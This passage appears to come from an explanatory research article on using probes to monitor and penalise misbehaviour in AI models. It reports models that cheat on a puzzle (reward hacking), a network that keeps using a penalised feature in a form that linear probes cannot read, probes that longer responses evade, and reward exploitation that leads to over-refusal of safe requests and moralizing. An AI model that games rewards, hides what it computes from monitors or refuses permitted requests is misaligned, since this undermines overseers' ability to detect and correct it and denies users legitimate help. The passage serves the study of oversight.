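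This reply is limited because the researchers tested the probes on the number puzzle by running the updated models on transcripts from the original model. The results show that an updated model still represents cheating when it processes another model's cheating, but not that a probe would catch the updated model's own cheating. The penalty had nearly eliminated cheating, so there would have been few such cases to examine. A harder test would use models that continue to cheat despite the penalty.

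In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues showed that unwanted behaviour can continue without a simple probe detecting it. They repeatedly removed the direction that represented an unwanted feature. When they updated the direction every ten steps or less, a linear probe could explain almost none of the feature's variation (R² of at most 0.014). But the network still used the feature, and its accuracy stayed at 0.80, close to the best possible. It had combined the feature with others in a non-linear code, which a small neural network used as a probe could read almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). Updating the probe more often had made the information harder to find, even though it is an obvious precaution. The result comes from a single run.

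Training strengthened whatever way of reaching a low error was still available, without any intention by the network to hide anything. A probe can also fail for more mundane reasons. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), simple probes that averaged over a response or used only its last token became easy to evade as responses grew longer. The researchers replaced them with a probe that learns which parts of the response to weigh most heavily.

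Treating the score as a fixed reward protects the probe better, but the model can then exploit the reward. In the experiment on harmful answers, a reward based on a frozen copy of the model cut harmfulness scores from about 0.7 to 0.01, but it also made the models refuse 14–20% of safe requests in one test. With much longer training, the answers turned into moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which scored well because they contained little harm.

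Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their mostly favourable results may not hold for the largest models and training runs. Even in their experiments, a spare probe in another layer would not always have helped. The penalty on harmful answers acted on layer 19, but when its gradient passed through the probe, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward. Refitting them required labelled examples of harmful and harmless answers. Developers can collect such examples for a behaviour they know about, but not for a proxy that nobody has noticed.
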